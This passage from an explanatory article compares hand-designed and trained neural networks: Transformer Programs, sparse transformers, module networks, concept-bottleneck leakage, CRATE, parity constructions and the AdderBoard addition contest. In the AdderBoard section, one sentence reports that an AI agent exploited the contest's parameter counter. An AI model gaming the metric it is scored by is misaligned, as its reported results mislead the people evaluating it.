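These programs are much longer than those a person would write, who could program reversal in a few lines of RASP. One sorting program of about 300 lines relied partly on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling an early position and a 4 when filling a later one. Friedman and colleagues concede that the programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

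The accuracy of Transformer Programs also fell when the researchers raised the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16. Ordinary transformers got worse too, but more slowly, and were more than 50 percentage points ahead in the hardest setting.

To find out why, the researchers returned to reversal. A two-layer program based on the RASP solution would work at any length, so the allowed parts were sufficient. But training from random choices on inputs of up to 16 tokens reached only 23 to 24% accuracy. When the researchers set the attention rules and the variables each part reads by hand, and trained the rest, accuracy was 99.9% in two runs and 80.8% in a third. Leaving only the second head's choice of variables to training lowered accuracy to between 14% and 20%, whereas leaving only the MLP's choice to training still gave about 95%. The main obstacle was therefore finding the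 right attention pattern, which is also the easiest part for a person to write down for this task.

On language tasks, Transformer Programs were competitive with small ordinary transformers. They scored 76.1 on finding and classifying names in news articles, compared with 70.5 for the ordinary transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that ignores context. They also came within three percentage points of ordinary transformers on four text classification tasks. But a simple model that ignores word order came within about one point of the Transformer Programs on three of those tasks, so only the fourth, classifying questions, tests much beyond word choice.

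### Formulas from trained weights

*Weights to Code* describes a version in which each variable is a single number, possibly a fraction, rather than one of a fixed set of values. Its heads learn to copy a number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers. As before, lowering the temperature turns soft choices into definite ones. But extracting the program takes more guesswork. Software tests whether each head follows a recognisable pattern, such as "copy the previous value", and searches for a short formula that fits each MLP's inputs and outputs.

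One network learned the XOR of the last two bits. The extracted code contained awkward constants such as 0.41 and 3.57, but after simplification and rounding it became

output = x + y − 2xy

This is another correct way to write the function from the hand-built XOR network, with a product in place of the AND neuron. Extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, including addition, parity and some simple physics, but only 2% accurate on a task about magnetic motion. The benchmark left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express, so the success rate applies to a favourable selection of tasks.

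Designers can influence which algorithm a network learns, without writing the algorithm themselves, by changing the components available to it. Networks trained to return the larger of two numbers normally used an MLP to calculate it, but networks without MLPs learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. These experiments used small networks, and some tasks would need more layers as their inputs grew longer.

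### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed a much looser restriction, which allowed them to train language models on ordinary Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, but the method doesn't require it to have a function people can understand.

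The OpenAI researchers tested whether readable functions emerged anyway by choosing 20 simple tasks and searching for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. One circuit predicts whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark. An early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to determine the closing mark.

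Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on longer nested lists, and that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

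The prediction is good evidence that they understood this circuit. But explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and they chose three that looked simple. Some neurons also had other meanings outside the tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits, since one weight can take part in many circuits. It found explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models.

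Sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. The team has therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. If the sparse model can replace parts of the dense one without changing the dense model's output, people could study the sparse version instead. The results so far are preliminary.

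### Assigned meaning or readable form

The methods offer different guarantees, and none of them has produced a large network with a fully specified design:

| Method | Who chooses what the parts compute | What successful training provides | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange training | People | Swaps of assigned parts have the designed effect | 12-layer BERT, with one assigned variable |
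| Strict interchange training | People | Swaps of unassigned parts also leave answers unchanged | Small transformers, including one with six layers |
| Transformer Programs | Training | Python code that matches the network exactly | Three layers with eight heads each |
| *Weights to Code* | Training | Short formulas that closely fit the network | Small transformers |
| Weight-sparse training | Training | Few connections, with no fixed meaning for any part | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

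Interchange training ties part of a network to a meaning that people chose, but swaps can confirm the match only on the tested inputs, and the weights inside that part may be as hard to read as any others. The code from a Transformer Program reproduces the network's behavior exactly on every input, but its variables may not correspond to anything a person would have chosen.

The methods also differ in the computation and human effort they require. Every interchange update requires running the network on two inputs, and strict training adds further updates for the unassigned parts and for ordinary accuracy. People must also supply the causal model and the mapping. A Transformer Program for one of the RASP tasks takes only 5 to 15 minutes to train, but Friedman and colleagues tried eight layouts with five random starts each, for 40 runs per task. Larger programs are also less accurate than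 ordinary transformers, and longer training may not close the gap if the search for attention patterns gets stuck.

A designer could try to combine the approaches by using swaps to train some of a Transformer Program's named variables to hold what the designer specifies. This might help training find attention patterns. When someone already knows the difficult patterns, though, Friedman and colleagues' reversal experiment suggests that it can be enough to write those by hand and train only the rest.

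## Why trained parts depart from their assigned roles

Interchange training rewards chosen parts of a network for having the effects a designer assigned to them. More often, designers assign roles through the layout of the network, train it mainly on final answers and expect the parts to specialise as planned. Neural module networks, concept bottleneck models and a transformer called CRATE all follow this pattern to some degree. When researchers checked what the parts of these networks compute, they often found that the networks gave right answers even though the parts weren't performing their assigned roles.

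### Splitting a question into modules

A neural module network answers a question by dividing it into steps and giving each step to a small network, called a module. To check whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a picture, it runs a short program:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

To check a sentence saying that all the dogs in an image are black, the `find` module should locate every dog, `filter` should keep only the black ones, and `count` should count whatever it receives. The sentence is true if the number of dogs equals the number of black dogs. The program explains the answer only if each module does what its name describes, but training usually gives feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

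*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested this on photographs and text. In the photograph task, NLVR2, the network decides whether a sentence is true of two images. Standard software draws boxes around possible objects, and each module gives every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts marked the boxes that each module should choose. The researchers scored the modules with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. They supplied the correct program every time, so mistakes in translating the sentence couldn't affect the result.

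The basic network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, about the same as an ordinary model without modules (71.7%). But its modules scored only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89 with the software's boxes. In one example about dogs, the network gave the right answer even though `find` had taken over the work of `filter` and missed a dog. In another, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` returned the correct total of three.

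### Making the modules do their jobs

Part of the problem was that the `count` module received the image features as well as the probabilities from earlier modules, and had enough layers to do some of those modules' work. If `count` can find the dogs itself, training puts little pressure on `find` to learn to do so.

Subramanian and colleagues tried two simpler counters that have no access to the image. One adds up the probabilities. It has no weights to train, so training can correct a wrong total only by changing the earlier modules. It is also crude, since twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each produce a count of one dog. The other counter has fewer than 300 weights and learns to ignore overlapping boxes and low probabilities.

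The word representations also gave modules information meant for other modules. They came from a language model that, like most, mixes information from the whole sentence into each word. In "red car", the representation of "car" may also contain "red", so `find` can look for red cars and leave `filter` with nothing to do. The researchers prevented this by blanking out the words that a module wasn't supposed to use. They also tried training `find` and `filter` beforehand on another dataset that labeled the correct boxes.

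| Version of the network | Sentences judged correctly | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Counter that sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small trained counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, labelled boxes beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most faithful version lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, and its modules still reached only about half the possible score. Using the labelled boxes did not reduce accuracy, but somebody had to produce them. Faithfulness also depended heavily on the object. `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so a module that performs its assigned role on familiar inputs may not do so on rare ones.

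In the text task, DROP, a model answers questions about a written passage. The faithfulness score for this task measures how much probability each module gives to the right words, and lower is better. Extra training on which numbers and dates to pick out lowered the score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly raised answer quality, from 65.3 to 65.7 out of 100.

When a module is missing, other modules may also have to do its work. To find the longest touchdown in a football report, `find` should select every touchdown and a sorting module should pick the longest. Without the sorting module, `find` has to pick the longest one. Networks without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4, where a lower score means greater faithfulness. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a clear loss of faithfulness. It is a loss compared with the network that had extra training, which scored 6.5, but not compared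 with the network without that training, which scored 11.2.

In another version, a module called `extract-answer` could skip all the steps and predict the answer directly from the text. Removing it improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better) but reduced the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Some questions evidently need a kind of reasoning that the other modules don't provide.

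On the photographs, the least faithful network tended to cope best with new combinations of steps. On text, networks trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" were tested on minimums and "less than". Adding training targets for the modules' own outputs raised the answer score from 32.3 to 78.3.

### A network that passes only masks

The Transparency by Design network (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) restricts what its modules can pass to one another. It answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, such as cubes and spheres. A module that locates things passes on only a mask, which holds one number between 0 and 1 for each location in the image. People can display the mask as a heat map to see what the module has picked out.

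An example from MIT Lincoln Laboratory is the question "what color is the large metal cube?" One module highlights the large objects, another keeps the metal ones among them, and a third keeps the cube. A final module reads the colour from that region and outputs "red".

Several design choices keep the modules to these roles. The module that reads the colour multiplies the image features by the mask, so it cannot use anything the mask hides. In some earlier module networks, later modules could learn to ignore the masks. The masks also don't use a softmax, which would give a lone car a value of 1 but each of two cars only 0.5. The same number would then mean different things in different pictures.

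Two of the modules are hand-written. "And" takes the smaller of two mask values at each location, and "Or" takes the larger. Where one mask has 0.8 and the other has 0.3, "And" gives 0.3 and "Or" gives 0.8. Neither module has trainable parameters, so training cannot make either depart from its assigned role.

The masks in the published examples highlight the expected objects at each step. The network answered 98.7% of the test questions correctly, more than earlier module networks did. The masks also showed some stray activity in the background, which hadn't hurt accuracy. Mascharka and colleagues used the masks to refine the network, and accuracy rose to 99.1%.

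*Transparency by Design* is good evidence that readable modules don't have to be less accurate, at least on its task. It is weaker evidence that masks alone would have fixed the NLVR2 network, whose modules also passed on only one probability per box, because photographs of safety pins are much harder than rendered cubes and many of the paper's modules had layouts designed for their specific jobs.

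### How 0.9 and 0.6 can both mean "yes"

Concept bottleneck models, such as a bird classifier that predicts wing colour before species, have a simpler layout than module networks. The label predictor, which outputs the final label, takes only the predicted concepts as input. Users can read the concepts as reasons for the label and correct any that are wrong.

Training such a model usually involves two losses, one for the concepts and one for the label. The concept loss directly rewards the concept part for performing its assigned role, which ordinary training of module networks does not do. Even so, the concept scores can carry unintended information, which is called leakage.

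Suppose a crow and a blackbird both have black wings, and no other concept in the model distinguishes them. The model gives the crow a score of 0.9 for "black wings" and the blackbird 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as a correct "yes". But the label predictor can learn that 0.9 means crow and 0.6 means blackbird and identify the species every time, whereas it could only guess from the true concept value, which is 1 for both birds.

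Training allows this because leaking the species can lower the total loss. The usual concept loss for a true concept is −ln(score), which is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.51 for 0.6. If the two species are equally common, giving one bird 0.9 and the other 0.6 produces an average concept loss of 0.31, about 0.20 more than giving both 0.9. But the average label loss falls from 0.69 for guessing to nearly zero. If the two losses have equal weight, the total falls by almost 0.5.

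The problem appears when someone corrects a concept score. An expert who sees the blackbird's score of 0.6 might raise it to 1, since the wings are certainly black. But the label predictor has learned to treat high scores as a sign of a crow, so the correction makes it label the blackbird a crow.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes the experiments that first exposed such leakage. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image affected each concept score and found that a model could predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features. That year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that graded scores let the label predictor pick up information about the label or about other concepts. Raman and colleagues later found that concept scores could respond to the wrong part of an image.

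Adding more concepts doesn't necessarily keep them to their assigned meanings. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes a proof that if each image is represented by d numbers, and weighted sums of those numbers can separate the classes, then a number of random concepts roughly proportional to d will almost certainly keep the classes separable. A model could therefore classify well even if its concept names mean nothing.

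### Measuring and limiting leakage

Two recent measures compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. Concept-task leakage is the information that a predicted concept carries about the label beyond what its true value carries. In the bird example, the true concept gives no information about which of the two species the bird is, but the predicted score gives one bit, which is enough to identify the species. Inter-concept leakage is the information that two predicted concepts carry about each other beyond what their true values carry.

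*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four kinds of model, each trained once:

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves more room for other information. Their higher leakage here is consistent with the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to leak more. The energy-based model's near-zero leakage scores are misleading because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't leak information into the prediction.

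The simplest way to stop graded scores from leaking information is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the label predictor sees it, so that the crow and the blackbird look the same. The label predictor can also be trained separately on the true concepts, so that it never learns to use a score like 0.6. *Concept Flow Models* instead divides classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. A tree with m decisions would need about m times as many random concepts to keep all the classes separable.

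All of these remedies reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. A model that must tell crows from blackbirds by wing colour alone will fail unless it gets the missing information another way. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a bird dataset with only 22 concepts. A model whose label predictor was trained separately on the true concepts identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model with 500 extra unnamed neurons beside its concepts identified 73.3%.

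Large hybrids trained in the usual way largely ignored corrections to their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga fixed this with a third term in the loss:

loss = label loss + concept loss + λ · (label loss after setting every concept to its true value)

With the true values in place, "black wings" is 1 for both the crow and the blackbird, so the model has to represent the difference between them elsewhere, such as in the unnamed neurons. It also has to use the true values well. After this training, correcting concepts improved the hybrid's answers, and the hybrid predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the model without leakage.

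The hybrid also used the concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most important inputs to each model's label predictor, and on average 4.31 of the five were the same. Two separately trained models without leakage shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the extra loss term shared only 2.01 with the model without leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and argues that partial explanations are still useful, especially since a model limited to an incomplete list of concepts would be much less accurate. That is a good argument for using the hybrid to identify birds. But the named concepts can't fully explain the hybrid's answers, because the difference of almost 26 points in accuracy comes from information they don't cover. The concept neurons keep to their assigned roles because 500 other neurons, which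 have no assigned roles, can carry that information.

For language models, Espinosa Zarlenga compares this approach with steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken one feature found by a sparse autoencoder and leave the rest of the model's information in place. The aim is to confine each concept to a known place without removing other information. But nobody assigned these features their roles, and Paulo and Belrose's experiment showed that a short description can be a poor predictor of when such a feature is active.

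### A transformer built from an equation

CRATE gives its layers mathematical roles instead of named concepts. Its designers chose a goal for the whole network and built each layer to take one step towards it. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) claims that this makes every layer interpretable.

The goal is to increase a quantity called sparse rate reduction:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ · (number of non-zero entries in Z)

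Z holds the representations of all the tokens, which are small patches when the input is an image. R estimates how many bits are needed to store them to a given precision. Rᶜ estimates how many are needed when each attention head encodes the tokens using only its own small set of directions. A high R with a low Rᶜ means that the tokens vary widely overall but fit into a few simple groups. The last term favours representations that are mostly zeros.

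Each layer has two steps. The attention step is meant to lower Rᶜ, which the designers call compression, and the next step, which replaces the MLP, is meant to make the representation sparser. Each head learns the directions it uses through ordinary training on image labels, so the designers specify what each step should achieve but not which features it should find.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the attention step raises Rᶜ, although it was designed to lower it. The layer should lower Rᶜ by moving down its gradient. The exact gradient takes a lot of computation, so the designers approximate it with two simpler terms and then drop one, and the remaining term increases Rᶜ.

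The effect is visible even with a single number. If Z is just z = 0.5 and all constants are 1, its storage cost is ½ ln(1 + z²):

| Step | New z | Storage cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.112 |
| Exact: z − z/(1 + z²) | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Approximate, with both terms: z − (z − z³) | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| Approximate, with one term dropped: z + z³ | 0.625 | 0.165 |

The approximation works well until the term that shrinks z disappears. CRATE's real attention step also contains a softmax, but Hu and colleagues found the same problem there. When they ran 12 attention steps in a row with random directions, every step raised Rᶜ.

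The full network matched its intended behavior better than its attention steps did. Before training, the complete measure improved through roughly the first nine of 12 layers and then got worse. Hu and colleagues suspect the ReLU in the second step does some of the compression that attention was supposed to do. Training then moved nearly every layer further from the stated goal. They suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and that training restores information needed for the labels.

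They also compared several versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention step as derived | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Sign reversed, so that attention compresses | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output weights rearranged | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| CRATE as its designers use it, with free output weights | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Correcting the sign helped, so doing the assigned job doesn't hurt accuracy. But the most accurate version lets training choose output weights that the derivation had fixed, so the layer no longer corresponds to the equation.

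*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook written partly by CRATE's designers, gives a more favourable account. It reports that Rᶜ and the measure of non-sparsity both fall through almost every layer of CRATE. It also reports that the last layer's attention picks out the main objects in an image, although training used only labels for whole images.

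These measurements don't rule out Hu and colleagues' explanation. The textbook compares the outputs of the attention steps in consecutive layers. The sparsifying step comes between them, so it could be responsible for the fall. The book also keeps the shrinking term in its derivation but leaves it out of the layer it then builds.

The later *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024) avoids this approximation by starting from a different formula for compression, whose gradient is easier to compute. But according to Buchanan and colleagues, the formula assumes that each head's directions are at right angles to one another, which the network does not enforce in practice. Its layers may therefore still depart from the equation they were derived from.

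### Matching the remedy to the cause

Most of these departures have one or more of three causes, which call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss doesn't reward the role | `find` learns only from true-or-false answers | Train the part on its own output too | Someone has to supply the right outputs |
| A part receives or passes on more than its role requires | Concept scores also reveal the species | Round the scores, or hide irrelevant inputs | Less accuracy if the task needs the lost information |
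| Neighbouring parts adapt to each other | The label predictor learns that 0.6 means blackbird | Train the parts separately, or write one by hand | One part can no longer make up for another's mistakes |

Fixing one cause may not fix the others. Concept models are already trained to predict concepts correctly, but their concept scores can still encode information about the species, which the label predictor can learn to use. In the NLVR2 network, a smaller counter, labelled boxes and isolated words each raised the module score, and combining all three gave the best result.

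Training a part to perform its role can also help other parts perform theirs. In the DROP experiments, the extra training covered only the modules that pick out numbers and dates, but the score for `find` also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6. Presumably, once those modules did their own jobs, training put less pressure on `find` to do anything outside its role.

Some remedies train a part based on how the rest of the network uses its output. Interchange intervention training does this by swapping values between inputs, and Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term by inserting true concept values. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga applied that term to an ordinary network, assigning 22 of its neurons to concepts without training the neurons to predict them. The neurons still came to match their concepts fairly well. Given one image with a concept and one without it, the assigned neuron responded more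 strongly to the first about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hu and colleagues added CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, to the training loss, which raised accuracy by up to 1.1 percentage points. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) moves one part of the objective, keeping the representations spread out, from the layers into the loss, so the layers have to handle only compression and sparsity.

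Changing the loss can't correct a mistake in the design, however. CRATE's attention step was meant to lower Rᶜ, but it raised Rᶜ with random directions, before any training. Lehmann's written game players, by contrast, worked until training changed their weights. Designers can catch an error like CRATE's with little compute by running each layer on random inputs and checking that the quantity it should lower falls.

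## Where designed and trained networks reach different solutions

People and gradient descent look for weights in different ways, so one may succeed where the other fails. Comparing them requires asking separately whether a network has any weights that do the task well, whether people can construct such weights, and whether training finds them.

When either hand construction or training fails to find good weights, they may still exist, because the other method sometimes finds them. Friedman and colleagues' networks learned to reverse longer sequences well only when people wrote the attention patterns. On handwritten digits, training did far better than Astra's written weights.

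*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that no weights let a transformer with "hard" attention compute parity (whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s) correctly at every length. In hard attention, each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Fixing a small fraction of the bits in the right way makes the heads attend to those bits and ignore almost all the rest. Parity depends on every bit, so the network must get some long strings wrong.

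### A hand-built transformer for parity

Ordinary attention combines information from many positions, so this proof doesn't apply to it. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives hand-written weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity for strings of any length.

A marker occupies position 0 and the bits follow it. Let n be the number of positions, including the marker, and k the number of 1s. The network works in four steps:

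1. A head in the first layer attends equally to every position. Attention can only average, so this gives k/n rather than k. The head also stores 1/n.
2. At each position i, three ReLU neurons in the MLP compute [relu(k − i − 1) − 2·relu(k − i) + relu(k − i + 1)] / n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else, so the network has marked the position whose number equals the count.
3. In the second layer, one head attends more strongly to odd positions and another to even ones. Each averages the marks, and the network subtracts the "even" average from the "odd" one.
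4. The difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even. The output layer turns it into a probability that k is odd.

Chiang and Cholak designed the position encoding to alternate between +1 and −1, so the network does not have to compute which positions are odd.

For the string 101, n is 4 and k is 2, so the mark is at position 2. When n is even, the size of the final difference is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c sets how strongly the heads focus on their positions. With c = 1, the difference is −0.095 and the network gives a probability of 0.476 that the count is odd, which is correct because it is below a half. But for 999 bits with an odd number of 1s, the probability is only about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak's implementation classified every tested string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000, but its loss approached one bit per string, the same as guessing.

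Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, fixed the low confidence. An extra layer leaves only the difference and its negative in the stream, and normalisation then makes even a tiny difference large. The fix is only partial when normalisation includes the small constant that standard software adds for numerical stability, because the loss then still grows with input length.

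*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another construction, with three layers. People can therefore write weights that solve parity. But Chiang and Cholak found that transformers could not learn the task in practice, and the networks that Shaw and colleagues trained did not generalise on it either.

### Why training misses it

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how strongly parity depends on its input. They measure this with average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs of length n:

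| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Report the first bit | 1 |
| Report whether most bits are 1 | Grows like √n |
| Parity | n |

Transformers learn the first two functions well. Flipping any bit of an n-bit string changes its parity, but changes an average over the string by only about 1/n. Hahn and Rofin prove that, as inputs get longer, a transformer that computes parity needs either larger weights or more amplification from layer normalisation. Amplification also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights.

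Their main theorem states how large this effect is. Suppose that a transformer outputs 1 or −1, and that we shift its weights by a tiny amount in a random direction. On long enough inputs, and apart from a small correction, the average squared change in the output is at least

average sensitivity / n

For parity, the bound equals 1. A network that outputs 0 for every string, and so gives no information about the answer, also differs from the correct one by exactly 1. For the majority function, the bound shrinks towards zero. The theorem requires a network wide enough for its depth, but the shift in the weights can be arbitrarily small if the inputs are long enough.

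Good weights for parity are therefore isolated among much worse ones. Hahn and Rofin also observed this in trained networks, where training on longer inputs made the loss steeper around the solutions for parity but not around those for majority. The theorem explains why training struggles with a function that a transformer can represent, which earlier theories about what transformers can represent did not. It doesn't prove that gradient descent can never reach an isolated solution.

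Language models could write more robust versions of Lehmann's fragile game players, but nobody can write a transformer that robustly computes parity on long inputs in a single pass.

According to Hahn and Rofin, the fragility disappears if the transformer writes intermediate results to a scratchpad as it goes. Each step can then depend on only a couple of bits, such as the parity so far and the next bit. Recurrent networks also work in steps, reading their input one item at a time, and they learn parity easily.

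Training can also succeed on much more complicated tasks if the network has to learn only one step. *Can You Train a Computer?*, a post by dimitrisp, reports that a transformer learned by gradient descent to execute one step of SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language, over a limited memory. When run in a loop, the transformer executes programs it was not trained on with over 99.5% accuracy.

### AdderBoard

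People can design networks that add two ten-digit numbers, and training can also produce them, so we can compare how compact the two kinds of solution are. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs AdderBoard, a contest for the smallest transformer that can do this addition. It began when he asked two coding agents to train one. Codex's transformer had 1,644 parameters and Claude Code's had 6,080.

An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It must have at least one self-attention layer and produce its answer one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input. The surrounding code must be generic, so entrants can't use Python to line up digits or track carries. Written and trained entries have separate leaderboards, and trained entries may use any general-purpose learning algorithm.

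By April 2026, the best entry on the leaderboard for designed networks had 10 parameters, and the best on the leaderboard for trained networks had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a smaller trained network, with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a smaller designed network, with 5 parameters, created by an AI agent.

| Network | Weights | Parameters | Accuracy |
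|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first attempt | Trained | 6,080 | 100% |
| Codex's first attempt | Trained | 1,644 | 99.04% |
| Leaderboard's best trained entry, April 2026 | Trained | 62 | 100% |
| Zarechnev | Trained | 57 | 100% |
| Leaderboard's best written entry, April 2026 | Written | 10 | 100% |
| Ganesan | Written | 5 | 100% |

A network can be this small because the rules let it reuse its own output. Suppose that it writes the units first. Let a and b be the previous pair of digits and s the digit it wrote for them. Then

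a + b − s = 10 · (carry out of that pair) − (carry into it)

To check for a carry, the network adds the previous pair of digits and subtracts the digit it wrote for them. The result is 9 or 10 if the pair produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't, so a single threshold can tell the two cases apart. For 47 + 85, the units add up to 12 and the network writes 2. At the tens, 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, so there is a carry, and the network adds 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and writes 3. Then 4 + 8 − 3 = 9, so there is another carry, which becomes the 1 at the front of 132.

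Ganesan's network gets all its carries through this kind of feedback. Its two attention heads use a position signal that repeats every 11 positions, which is the distance between matching digits when one symbol separates two ten-digit numbers. The agent designed the network in a single run that took eight minutes and cost about a dollar.

The parameter counts leave out much of the design. The contest counts a shared weight only once and doesn't count fixed position encodings, so the 11-position signal adds nothing to the total. *TinyAdder*'s author admits that this written network, with nine parameters, pushes the rules. Ganesan gives the previous record as 6 parameters, which is disputed, or 10 under a strict count. Ganesan also reports that the agent exploited the parameter counter in its next session. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a separate, stricter contest that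 also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants.

People also designed much of the structure of the trained entries. Zarechnev began with a 242-parameter architecture and reduced it in twelve steps, looking for regularities in the trained weights and building them into the next version. For example, training had placed the ten digits on an ellipse whose axes differed by only 0.5%, so the next version fixed them to a circle, which saved a parameter. The final network uses one matrix for three jobs, and all its weights still start from random values.

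People also had to choose the training examples carefully. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, hardly ever occur in random sums. Zarechnev first trained mostly on sums with many carries, then phased them out on a fixed schedule. All three random starts of a 74-parameter network succeeded this way, compared with only about one in ten for a 75-parameter network trained with an earlier recipe.

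Zarechnev calls the difference in size between written and trained networks the "discoverability gap" and attributes it to not knowing the solution in advance. In March 2026, the trained network was about 1.4 times as large as the written networks it was compared with, which had 36 to 40 parameters. It is 5.7 times as large as the ten-parameter entry and 11.4 times as large as Ganesan's.

This ratio compares the best results so far, and neither is a proven minimum. Several early entrants saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, but trained entries now have less than a tenth of that number. Some of Zarechnev's restrictions also failed in a larger network and then worked in a smaller one.

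### Memorising facts

People know an algorithm for addition and only have to fit it into weights. They have no comparable algorithm for memorised facts, which probably make up much of what a language model's weights store. An open challenge for interpretability researchers is to write weights that memorise as many facts as trained weights do.

Each fact in the challenge consists of two input tokens and a label, all matched at random, so the network can't use any pattern to save space. The network has one hidden layer. Every token has one weight for each hidden neuron, and a different set of weights applies when the token comes second:

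neuron j = relu(weight from first token + weight from second token)

The network then scores each label with a weighted sum of the neurons and picks the label with the highest score. Entrants may use formulas, greedy procedures or combinatorial constructions, but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. The hidden layer must have fewer neurons than there are input tokens, so the network cannot use a separate neuron for each token.

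The organisers' own solution identifies a label by the neurons that stay silent:

1. Assign several neurons to each label. Labels share neurons, but any two labels should share as few as possible.
2. For each neuron, list all the facts whose labels use it. Give a weight of −1 to the tokens that occur most often in the first place, and do the same for the second place.
3. If a fact on the list has no −1 yet, give both of its tokens a weight of 0. Give every remaining token a weight of 1.
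4. Connect each neuron to its labels with the same negative weight, and set all other output weights to zero.

Suppose a neuron's list contains the facts (a, p), (a, q), (b, q) and (c, r). Token a is the most common in the first position and q is the most common in the second, so both get −1. The only fact containing neither is (c, r), and its tokens get 0. The remaining tokens, b and p, get 1.

| Input | Sum of weights | Neuron |
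|---|---|---|
| (a, p), on the list | −1 + 1 = 0 | Silent |
| (a, q), on the list | −1 − 1 = −2 | Silent |
| (b, q), on the list | 1 − 1 = 0 | Silent |
| (c, r), on the list | 0 + 0 = 0 | Silent |
| (b, p), not on the list | 1 + 1 = 2 | Active |
| (a, r), not on the list | −1 + 0 = −1 | Silent, by accident |

All the neurons for the right label are inactive, so that label scores zero. A wrong label gets a negative score if even one of its neurons is active. The network fails when accidents like the one in the last row turn off every neuron for a wrong label, because the two labels then tie. The organisers try different numbers of neurons per label, and different numbers of tokens with a weight of −1, to find the best combination.

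### Capacity and the remaining gaps

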